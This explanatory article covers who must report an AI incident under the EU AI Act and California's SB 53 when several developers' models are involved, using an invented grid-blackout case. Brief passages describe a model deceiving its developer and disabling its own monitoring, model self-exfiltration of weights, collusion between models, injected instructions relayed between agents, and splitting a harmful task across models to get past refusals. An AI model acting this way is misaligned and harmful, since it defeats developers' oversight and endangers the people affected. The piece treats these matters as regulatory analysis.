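# Who reports an AI incident that involves several developers' models under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

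## What must a model developer report under the EU AI Act and SB 53?

The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) require companies that develop the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents to a public authority. Under both laws, each developer has this duty separately, for its own models. Some harmful events involve models from several developers, and the question is then which of those developers, if any, must report.

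The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers AI in almost every sector, with stricter rules where the risk is higher. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report incidents since 2 August 2025. SB 53 is much narrower, covering only the developers of the largest models and mainly the risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, lists it as effective from 1 January 2026.

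Incident reports are meant to let the government follow emerging risks and respond to them in time, according to the findings that open the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the problem behind the law as an "evidence dilemma", in which rules made too early may turn out to be bad and waiting leaves people exposed. The companies hold most of the relevant knowledge, and incident reports are one way to get some of it from them. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

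### Models and systems

Much of what follows depends on the difference between a model and a system. A model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that turn an input into an output. An AI system is a product built around a model by adding an interface, standing instructions, access to data and often tools for searching the web or running code. For example, ChatGPT is a system built around OpenAI's GPT models. A software firm that rents a GPT model from OpenAI and uses it to build a claims assistant for insurers has also built a system.

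Under the AI Act, a provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. OpenAI is therefore the provider of the GPT model, and the software firm is the provider of the claims assistant. The firm is also a downstream provider because it builds on another company's model. The insurer is a deployer because it uses the assistant in its own work.

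Article 55 of the EU AI Act, *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, covers only models. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications". Providers of certain systems have a separate reporting duty under Article 73.

SB 53, by contrast, defines models and the people who train them. A company that builds a product on someone else's model has no reporting duty under SB 53 unless it has also trained a model above the threshold.

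### The EU: serious incidents

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident or malfunction counts as serious if it involves an AI system and results, directly or indirectly, in any of these harms:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights;
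- serious harm to property or the environment.

This category is wide enough to include a single death, even if the AI was only an indirect cause. But someone or something must actually have been harmed, so near misses are excluded. The definition refers to AI systems, although model developers have to apply it too. That makes some sense, since a model rarely hurts anyone except through a system. Applying it often requires a model developer to work out what part its model played in the failure of a product that another company built and runs.

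Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to keep track of, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to address them". Providers must report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. They must do so "without undue delay", but the article doesn't set a number of days.

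The Act mainly uses the amount of computation in training to decide which models have systemic risk. It presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

More models pass the threshold every year. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, which model providers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the Act. In its part on serious risks, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these obligations. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of covered models. They also warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models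 would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and they asked the Commission to update the threshold. Unless it does, more and more companies will have to report incidents under the existing law.

A developer that has signed the Code may have promised to report incidents with unreleased models that the Act, read narrowly, does not cover. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Code, however, commits its signatories to tracking and reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which, according to its recitals, includes development before release.

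The Code also turns "without undue delay" into days. Under its Commitment 9, a signatory must send an initial report within:

- 2 days, for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days, for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, whether by an outsider or by the model itself;
- 10 days, for a death;
- 15 days, for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations.

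Developers have more time to report a death than a power failure, probably because a failing grid or water supply can continue to do damage while the report is being prepared.

The reporting deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its own model was involved, which may be long after the harm. It is enough for the developer to suspect a causal link "with reasonable likelihood". So two developers whose models contributed to the same event can have different deadlines, and a developer that never learns that its model was involved has no deadline under the Code.

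The Code's five-day category does not match the Act very well. A cybersecurity breach is not among the four harms in Article 3(49), and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority wherever the two differ. If an intruder copies a model's weights and nothing further happens, the Code sets a deadline for reporting it, but it is debatable whether the theft is a "serious incident" under the Act. A developer could therefore argue that it does not have to report the theft.

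An initial report does not have to be complete. The developer must update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report no later than 60 days after resolution. An incident is resolved once the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. If several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the developer may include them in the report on the first one, as long as it meets the first one's deadline. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

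Signing the Code is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of doing so. For that developer, the Code's deadlines of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days are at most a guide to what the AI Office is likely to consider reasonable.

Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. High-risk systems include those for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Providers report to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred, except that some reports go to the AI Office, mainly where one company provides both the model and the system. Providers generally have up to 15 days to report, but the limit is 10 days for a death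 and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

Article 73 has, in effect, no systems to apply to yet, because the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. The postponement was made by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a client alert from the law firm White & Case. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until then, Article 55 is the reporting duty that matters in practice. The amendment did not change the definition of a serious incident, the compute presumption or the wording of Articles 55 and 73.

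### California: critical safety incidents

SB 53's reporting duty falls on frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Unlike the EU AI Act, SB 53 gives developers no procedure for contesting the threshold and gives officials no power to designate a smaller model. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the EU's presumption but below SB 53's threshold. SB 53 encourages developers of such models to report but does not require it.

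SB 53's incident reporting duty applies regardless of revenue, so even a small company would have to report if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Several of the law's other duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million.

What it must report is a "critical safety incident", a term with four branches:

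1. Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights of a frontier model, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Roughly, this means a single incident of certain kinds that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property.
3. A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
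4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three branches all require that harm has already happened, and the first and third require death or physical injury. Stolen weights alone are therefore not enough, and neither is a model that escapes its developer's control and causes $100 million of damage but no death or injury. The third branch is also vague, because the act never defines "loss of control". The fourth branch doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. For example, an incident in which a model inside a laboratory switches off its own monitoring and conceals this could qualify, if it showed the necessary increase in risk.

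Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to disclose it. The 24-hour disclosure goes to whichever authority suits the incident, such as a police force, and need not go to Cal OES. SB 53 makes the 15-day rule "subject to" the 24-hour one but leaves unclear whether a call to the police also satisfies the duty to report to Cal OES, so a cautious developer would contact both.

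Cal OES takes reports from developers and the public through an online portal, according to its page on SB 53, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A developer's report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but does not have to, whereas signatories of the EU Code must provide regular updates. The reports are confidential, and the act exempts them from California's public records law.

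In August, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI wanted the legislature to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards". Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop AI safety regulations. Neither step changes the statute, and no amendment to its reporting rules appears to have passed by early December 2026. In November, Ziosi wrote that California still needed to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

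### How far the two duties overlap

An event can be reportable in the EU but not in California, or the reverse. If a man dies after following a chatbot's medical advice, his death can be a serious incident in the EU, because a malfunctioning system may have led to it indirectly. A developer that has signed the Code has 10 days to report once it suspects that its model was involved. In California the death probably fits none of the four branches, because nobody stole any weights, one death is far below 50, and bad advice is hardly a loss of control. Conversely, the developer of the laboratory model that disables its monitoring may have to tell Cal OES, but without one of the four European harms it has no serious incident to report to the AI Office.

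| | AI Act, Article 55 | AI Act, Article 73 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) | Providers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers (model trained with more than 10^26 operations) |
| What triggers the duty | A serious incident: any of the four harms in Article 3(49) | The same four harms | A critical safety incident: any of the four branches |
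| To whom | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | National market surveillance authorities; AI Office for some systems | Cal OES; for imminent danger, any appropriate authority |
| How fast | Without undue delay; under the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 2, 10 or 15 days, in effect from December 2027 at the earliest | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger |

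## How can one incident involve several developers' models, and what can each developer see of it?

A multi-developer incident is a single harmful event that models from more than one developer contributed to. It can happen when agents react to each other, when one model's output feeds into another, when someone merges several models into one, or when a person divides a harmful task among several companies' models. The developers may have no contact with each other during the incident, and some may not know that anyone is using their model.

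### Agents that react to each other

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and with little human direction. The software around the model gives it a goal and a description of the current situation, and the model proposes an action. The software then carries out the action and returns the result to the model. If another company's agent changes the situation between two rounds of this loop, the two agents influence each other, even if neither company planned for it.

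*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents can together destabilise a market such as retail energy. If many customers let an agent shop for the cheapest supplier, a small price cut by one supplier could draw all the agents to it at once. That supplier responds to the surge by raising its price, the agents move to the next supplier, and that one raises its price too. Each agent has done what its user wanted, but together they have made the market unstable. As a precedent, the paper cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when algorithmic trading contributed to a fall that briefly wiped roughly $1 trillion off US shares.

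Misunderstandings between agents can also cause harm. A field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to two companies, and each agent then acts correctly on its own reading. In other cases, an attacker hides instructions in a message, and each agent that obeys them passes them on to the next.

Agents from different companies can communicate through shared protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent, which Google released in April 2025, connects one agent to another. *LAP* (2026) reports that production systems routinely combine them, with one agent passing a task to a specialist agent through Agent2Agent and the specialist getting the tools and information it needs through MCP. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) notes that the two agents may run on different models.

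Under Agent2Agent, an agent publishes a "card" that describes what it can do. Another agent reads the card and sends it a task, which then passes through states such as "submitted", "working" and "completed". The Agentic AI Foundation, which already looked after MCP, took on Agent2Agent in August, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The foundation explains that the protocol treats the agent on the other end as opaque, so its tools, memory, model and plan stay hidden. A company can therefore delegate work to another company's agent without learning which developer's model did the work. This makes it easier to connect unfamiliar systems, but it also makes it harder to work out which developers to contact after an accident.

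### Pipelines

In a pipeline, one model's output becomes another's input. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) gives some reasons companies combine models. They send simple subtasks to a cheap model and difficult ones to a powerful model, or they pair a specialised model, such as one for chemistry, with a general one. Some also keep an old model running beside its replacement because the upgrade would break parts of their system.

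A small error early in a pipeline can become a serious one later. Suppose that one developer's speech model transcribes a doctor's "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty", and a second developer's language model accurately turns the transcript into a clear instruction for a nurse, with the wrong dose. The speech model has made an ordinary transcription error, and its developer has no way to tell that this one mattered.

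### Merged models

A merged model combines the weights of two or more existing models. The simplest method is to average them. If a weight is 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in the other, it becomes 0.3. The models need the same architecture, so that each weight has a counterpart, and averaging tends to work well only if they were trained from the same base model. Averaging needs no new training data and little computing power. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download, so anyone can merge these models without having to tell the developers.

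A merged model produces its whole answer from the combined weights of its parent models, so no part of the answer comes from just one parent. If the model fails, the weakness may come from either parent or from the merge itself. An investigator can test each parent separately on the same input. If both handle it correctly, that suggests the merge caused the failure but doesn't prove it. Who counts as the merged model's developer is a separate legal question.

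### Misuse spread over several companies' models

Someone who wants help with a harmful task can also break it into harmless-looking pieces and take each piece to a different company's model. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, cites a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 2 70B. Together, the models produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, against under 3% when they worked separately. The experiment concerned a deliberate attacker who decided which model got which piece, although Nugteren presents the result as a failure that emerged solely from the interaction. Both models are now long out of date, but the method doesn't depend on their particular weaknesses, since a better model may still have no reason to refuse a harmless request.

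The same difficulty arises when an agent, rather than a person, hands out the pieces. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an orchestrating agent that sends each piece to a different sub-agent, so the harm is apparent only from all the sub-agents' records together. A developer that monitors only its own model sees only part of this activity and can miss the harm.

### How common are systems that mix developers?

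Many companies use models from several developers. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey of chief information officers by a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, 78% of respondents used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that about 81% were using or testing three or more families of models, up from 68% a year earlier. *State of AI Engineering*, by the monitoring company Datadog, found that over 70% of organisations used three or more models, based on usage data from more than a thousand Datadog customers.

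But a company can use OpenAI's model for customer service and Anthropic's for programming without either affecting the other. There is less evidence on models that work together. *Measuring Agents in Production* found that 59% of deployed agents coordinated several models, but this figure comes from only 22 systems, and the models may all have come from one developer. Datadog found that 59% of requests to agent applications led to just one service call, which makes a pipeline unlikely, while 18% led to three or more.

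Links between different companies' agents seem to be rarer still. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found few that deliberately connected their agents, apart from programming tools that start several workers at once. But the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported in April that more than 150 organisations supported Agent2Agent and that several industries were using it in production. Both can be true, because an organisation can support a standard without running much on it. The AI Agent Index for 2025 found that 20 of its 30 agents supported MCP, and that most relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Two agents that meet by chance could therefore easily run on rival developers' models, or on the same model.

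### The grid case

The following case is invented, but its parts are realistic. Automated systems such as Tesla's Autobidder, used at the Hornsdale battery in South Australia, already bid in electricity markets.

Firm S sells control-room software to the operator of a regional electricity grid in the EU. The software includes a dispatch agent that runs on Developer A's frontier model and keeps power lines within their limits. A battery trader uses a bidding agent that runs on Developer B's frontier model and decides when to charge a large battery and when to sell its power. The two agents communicate through Agent2Agent.

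Firm S's software also includes an alarm summariser, which condenses equipment alarms and the dispatch agent's status messages into a short list for the control-room staff. Firm S made the summariser by merging an open-weight model from Developer C with one from Developer D, and runs it on its own servers. The reporting duties in both the AI Act and SB 53 apply to A, B and C. D is a small developer whose model falls below both laws' thresholds.

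1. On a hot evening, a power line comes close to its limit. The dispatch agent switches some of the load to another line and offers a higher price for battery power.
2. The bidding agent accepts, and the battery stops charging and starts to supply power. The line now has room to spare.
3. The dispatch agent switches the load back and lowers the price. The bidding agent starts charging the battery again, and the line fills up.
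4. The cycle repeats every few minutes. The switching equipment at a substation overheats and sets off an alarm.
5. The summariser has hundreds of messages to condense and drops the warning, so the staff don't intervene.
6. The equipment fails, and the region loses power for six hours. Two people suffer serious injuries, and the damage to property comes to €40 million.

A's and B's models contributed to the incident because their agents reacted to each other. The merged model received some of its input from A's model, so those two also formed a pipeline. The switching might have stopped if either agent had behaved differently, and the staff could have stopped it if the warning had reached them.

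### What each party can see

Seven organisations each hold part of the evidence. Much of it is in traces, the stored records of an agent's messages, tool calls and intermediate steps. The table shows what each organisation would probably hold if nobody had agreed in advance to share records.

| | Prompts and outputs | Traces | Tool logs | Knowledge of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Those between the dispatch agent and A's model, until A deletes them | The model's reasoning and the tool calls it requested | Only results that firm S sent back to the model | News reports, unless firm S contacts A |
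| Developer B | Those between the bidding agent and B's model, until B deletes them | The model's reasoning and the tool calls it requested | Only results that the trader sent back to the model | News reports, with no sign of a link to B |
| Developer C | None | None | None | News reports, with no sign of a link to C |
| Developer D | None | None | None | News reports, with no sign of a link to D |
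| Firm S | All those of the dispatch agent and summariser | The dispatch agent's, perhaps without the model's full reasoning | The dispatch agent's | What the grid operator tells it |
| Battery trader | All those of the bidding agent | The bidding agent's, perhaps without the model's full reasoning | Bids and battery movements | The outage, but perhaps not its cause |
| Grid operator | The summaries its staff read | None, unless firm S shares them | Switching records and the original alarms | The outage, the damage and probably the injuries |

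If A searches its logs after the outage, it may well find nothing wrong, because each prompt describes a line that is nearly full or has room to spare, and each answer is a sensible response. The filters that developers run on live traffic wouldn't help much either. They look for harmful or rule-breaking content, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, and these exchanges contain none. Automated monitoring also misses many ordinary failures. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

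A has some clues, because firm S's software puts the bidding agent's messages and the readings from the line into the prompts it sends to A. An employee who read an hour of firm S's traffic in order would see the price repeatedly rise and fall. But A has many other customers and would need a reason to look at this one. A also couldn't tell from its logs why the battery kept switching, because B's model made those decisions. C and D have no logs to search, because firm S runs the merged model on its own servers.

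The grid operator, by contrast, knows about the harm and has the original alarm, but it may not know which developers' models are inside firm S's software, and it cannot see into the trader's agent at all. Each organisation keeps its own logs, and nobody can join them to reconstruct what happened, which Reid and colleagues call a "broken attribution chain". In the grid case, firm S knows that A, C and D supplied models but doesn't know about B, while the trader knows only about B.

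Even an investigator with all the logs could struggle to tell which agent caused an incident. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which leading AI systems correctly identified the agent responsible for a task's failure in 53.5% of cases, and the exact step in only 14.2%. Today's models would probably do better, but human experts also found this hard. They needed more than 30 hours and several rounds of discussion to label the failures, and they marked 15–30% of cases as uncertain. When several agents contribute to a failure, it may not be possible to attribute it to just one.

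### What records would an investigation need?

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt accident investigation methods from fields such as aviation. They look for three kinds of cause: system factors, such as training data, standing instructions and the software around the model; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent received; and cognitive errors, which are failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly.

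In the grid case, the summariser's failure to pick out the warning is an error of observation, and the merge may be the system factor behind it. The dispatch and bidding agents are harder to analyse separately, because each agent's behaviour is part of the other's context. A and B could each carry out a competent analysis and conclude that something outside its own agent caused the problem.

So that investigators can test such explanations, Ezell and colleagues want them to have activity logs, documentation of the system and its exact version, and information about its tools. They suggest putting redacted logs in the incident report and keeping complete ones for investigators who ask.

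Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, offer a more detailed list for security incidents, in which someone attacks an agent. Two editorial authors compared agents with other AI systems and drew on input from 23 experts in academia and industry. The experts, who are also co-authors, contributed on their own specialities and didn't have to endorse every part. The result is a synthesis of opinion rather than a survey, and the authors call their reporting scheme preliminary. It covers:

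- the agent's course of action: its messages with the user, the text of its reasoning, the origin and version of outside data, everything it read or wrote, and its autonomy, both as designed and in practice;
- its capabilities: the limits of what it trusts, the tools available to it, each tool it used with the inputs and responses, its actions on the operating system, its identity and authentication tokens, and the chain of delegation back to whoever started the task;
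- the wider system: the agents that were meant to take part, those that did, the protocols that coordinated them and all the messages between them.

The grid case has no attacker, but Pustozerova and colleagues say their description of an agent could also be used for safety incidents. Records of the wider system would be especially useful here, because the interaction between components can cause a failure even when each component works as expected. Someone would still have to combine the records. Firm S and the trader each have a copy of the messages between their agents, but if their clocks differ, even the order of events may be uncertain.

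The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short if an attacker compromises an agent gradually and nobody notices until later. They also note that the Act doesn't specify log fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. These logging rules apply only to high-risk systems and have been postponed until at least December 2027, so nobody in the grid case has to follow them yet.

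Model developers often keep data for much less time. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. Nothing in the grid case violates a usage policy. If A and B delete data after 30 days and the grid operator's engineers take six weeks to suspect the agents, both developers' records will be gone.

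## Under the EU AI Act, who reports when several developers' models fail together?

The AI Act has no special rule for incidents involving several developers' models. Under the most natural reading, each provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must work out whether its own model contributed to the harm and, if it concludes that it did, report the incident even if another provider also reports it. But a reluctant developer could find several arguments in the Act's wording for not reporting, and a developer that doesn't know its model played a part won't report anything.

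### A definition for systems and a duty for models

The Act defines serious incidents in terms of AI systems, but Article 55 binds developers of models. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which covers the separate duty for high-risk systems, acknowledges this mismatch. It refers model developers to Commitment 9 of the Code and to the Commission's guidelines on the scope of their obligations.

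A model developer must therefore establish that an AI system had an incident or malfunction that led to one of the four harms, and that its own model was part of the cause. In the grid case, the dispatch agent and the bidding agent are separate systems run by separate companies. A has to consider the dispatch agent and B the bidding agent, but nobody has to consider the two together.

Even the first step is hard when systems interact, because each may have worked as its maker intended. The European Commission's draft describes a malfunction as a system not performing as intended, or falling short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. Neither agent malfunctioned in that sense, since the dispatch agent kept the lines within their limits and the bidding agent charged the battery when power was cheap and sold when it was expensive. The Act also doesn't define "incident", which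 the draft interprets as an unplanned deviation in performance. A could argue that its customer's agent didn't deviate in this way.

That argument is weak, though, because the draft gives "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction. A dispatch agent that switches load back and forth every few minutes until a substation overheats is behaving unexpectedly.

The definition of an AI incident from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, covers a "series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of "one or more AI systems" leads to harm. The two agents' exchange would easily fit this definition. The European Commission quotes it in a footnote and wants incident monitoring under the Act to match the OECD's framework wherever possible, but the Act itself still refers to a single system.

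### How much of a cause does a model have to be?

Article 55 doesn't specify any link between the developer's model and the incident. Read literally, it would require every developer to report every serious incident, even those involving only competitors' models. The limit comes from *Recital 115*, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose. Under it, a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A recital can guide how an article is interpreted, but it cannot create or remove a duty.

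The recital's word "causes" sounds stricter than "directly or indirectly leads to", the phrase in the definition of a serious incident. B might argue that the interaction with A's model caused the blackout, not B's model itself, but the recital doesn't require the model to be the only cause. It also refers to the use of the model, so a developer can't avoid reporting just by showing that its model had no defects.

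The Code has a lower threshold. Under Measure 9.3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a signatory need only suspect with reasonable likelihood that its model directly or indirectly led to the harm. Commitment 9 also requires signatories to match the resources they spend on an incident to "the degree of involvement of their model", which implies that a model can be partly responsible. The Code doesn't say how small a part is too small to report. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open.

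The European Commission's draft offers a more precise test, under which an incident or malfunction is a cause if, without it, "the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred", or probably would not have. Lawyers call this a but-for test. The Commission wrote it for high-risk systems, but the AI Office could well apply the same reasoning to models.

Both agents in the grid case meet the test. If the dispatch agent had held its price steady, the battery would have stopped switching. If the bidding agent had waited half an hour before reacting, the line would have settled. Each agent's behavior was necessary for the blackout, so each counts as a cause of all of it. The test doesn't divide the harm between them, and neither developer can avoid reporting by showing that the other contributed more.

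The test works badly when either model alone would have been enough to cause the incident. Suppose two agents, running on different developers' models, both send a faulty command to disconnect the same substation. Either command alone would have cut the power, so if the test is applied strictly, neither counts as a cause and nobody has to report. The words "in its concrete form" may help if the outage would have started later or spread differently with only one command. The Code's references to involvement and suspicion fit such a case better, and a cautious developer would report.

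Another limit could matter more in practice. The draft recognises causation only when people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and it excludes unexpected errors by users. It doesn't explain whether another company's agent counts as a user. If it does, A could blame the blackout on unexpected behaviour by the bidding agent, and B could blame it on unexpected behaviour by the dispatch agent. That argument would be weak in an electricity market, where anyone who changes a price should expect traders to respond, but it might be stronger for agents that meet by chance on the open web.

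### Can a report name another developer's model?

Measure 9.2 of the Code lists nine items for a report. The Commission turned the list into a template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The law firm act legal gives the same nine items in its summary of the template, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The initial report must contain the first seven.

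| Item in the report | Could it mention another developer's model? | Could it help match two reports? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | No | Yes, if both developers give similar dates |
| 2. The harm and the victims | No | Yes, probably better than any other item |
| 3. The chain of events | Yes, in the developer's own words | Yes, if it names a place or a company |
| 4. The model involved | Possibly, though the item is in the singular | Only if the developer names both models |
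| 5. Material showing the model's involvement | Yes, if the logs contain another agent's messages | Yes, if both developers hold the same messages |
| 6. The developer's response | Only if it contacted the other developer | Seldom |
| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | Yes, for example to question another company | Yes |
| 8. Root cause analysis, with outputs and inputs | Yes, if another model produced some of the inputs | Yes |
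| 9. Connected patterns from monitoring | Possibly | Seldom |

The fourth item is "the model involved in the serious incident". The wording isn't limited to the signatory's own model, so A could name B's there as well. But the eighth item, which covers "the model's outputs" and what contributed to them, is written for a developer analysing one model, presumably its own. The Code's glossary defines a model as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so D's small model doesn't count as one, although A could still mention it in the chain of events.

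The eighth item, the root cause analysis, would reveal the most about an interaction. In it, A has to describe the inputs that contributed to its model's outputs, which in the grid case include the bidding agent's messages. But A can leave the analysis out of its initial report and add it later, as information becomes available. A also can't tell from the messages which model wrote them, because Agent2Agent hides this, so the finished analysis might refer only to "an external bidding agent".

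A report can comply with the Code without identifying B's model. Developers provide the information "to the best of their knowledge" and note what they don't yet have. They also redact whatever other EU law requires them to, which could include victims' personal details that would help match reports.

The nine items include no reference number for the event and no place to cite another developer's report. act legal remarks that one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which suggests the template doesn't have one. To connect A's report with B's, an official would have to compare the dates, the harm and the narrative.

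### No lead reporter and no duty to warn

Neither Article 55 nor Commitment 9 designates a lead reporter or provides for a joint report when an incident involves several developers' models. The Code does allow one developer to cover several similar incidents in a single report. A and B could agree to send the AI Office the same document, but each would still have to meet its own deadline and answer for its own model.

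Under the Code, the report that a developer submits before releasing a model can cover several models if the risk assessment for one makes no sense without the others (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, unofficial online edition). This seems to mean models from the same company. Commitment 9 has no comparable option.

The European Commission's text of the Code lists a model's tendency to collude with other AI models or systems, and "mis-coordination or conflict" with them, as possible sources of systemic risk. Signatories are supposed to draw on this list when they identify risks. A developer may therefore have to consider before release whether its model could get into a destructive loop with a rival's model, but it doesn't have to tell the rival if such a loop later causes a blackout.

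Measure 9.1 comes closest to a duty to warn. Signatories must tell downstream providers, users and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents. A could use B's channel as a third party, but it doesn't have to, and it would first need to know that B was involved. The same measure requires signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. B's staff might well read about the blackout, but they would have no reason to check their own model unless the coverage mentioned the battery trader.

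Other parts of the Code help companies share information within a single supply chain. A company that builds on a signatory's model can ask for more information about the model's capabilities and limitations, and the signatory normally has to answer within 14 days, according to Zacherl's edition. Firm S could therefore question A, and the company that built the bidding agent could question B. But the initial report on a disrupted power grid may be due in two days, so the answers could come too late for it. Firm S also couldn't use this right to question B, because it never bought B's model.

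That leaves the AI Office to alert B. If A's report mentions the bidding agent, officials could ask the trader which model it uses and then contact B. B would then become aware of its model's involvement, and its own deadline would start. This depends on an official reading A's report closely and following it up.

### Reports from the companies that build and use the systems

Article 73 of the Act provides a second reporting route, through the companies that supply and use high-risk systems. If two such systems from different companies contribute to an incident, each company reports on its own system to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products comply with EU rules.

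Under Article 26(5), the deployer, which is closer to the harm, must immediately inform the provider of any serious incident it identifies, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In its draft, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. In the grid case, the operator would call firm S, which would investigate. But neither would have to inform A, because Article 26(5) doesn't mention the developer of the underlying model.

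Article 25 governs cooperation between companies in the same supply chain. The 2026 amendment, which the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, revised two parts of it:

- Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI model inside it must sign a written agreement. It sets out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not.
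- Under Article 25(2), if another company takes over as provider, for example by substantially changing the system, the original provider must help it. This can include sharing documentation, known limitations and failure modes. The original provider is exempt if it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

The amendment also makes breaches of both paragraphs punishable by fines. Article 25(4) could help firm S get logs and explanations from A if their agreement covers incidents. It wouldn't oblige firm S to send anything back to A, although a sensible contract might. Article 25 also doesn't extend from firm S's supply chain to the trader or B, because the two chains meet only when their agents exchange messages.

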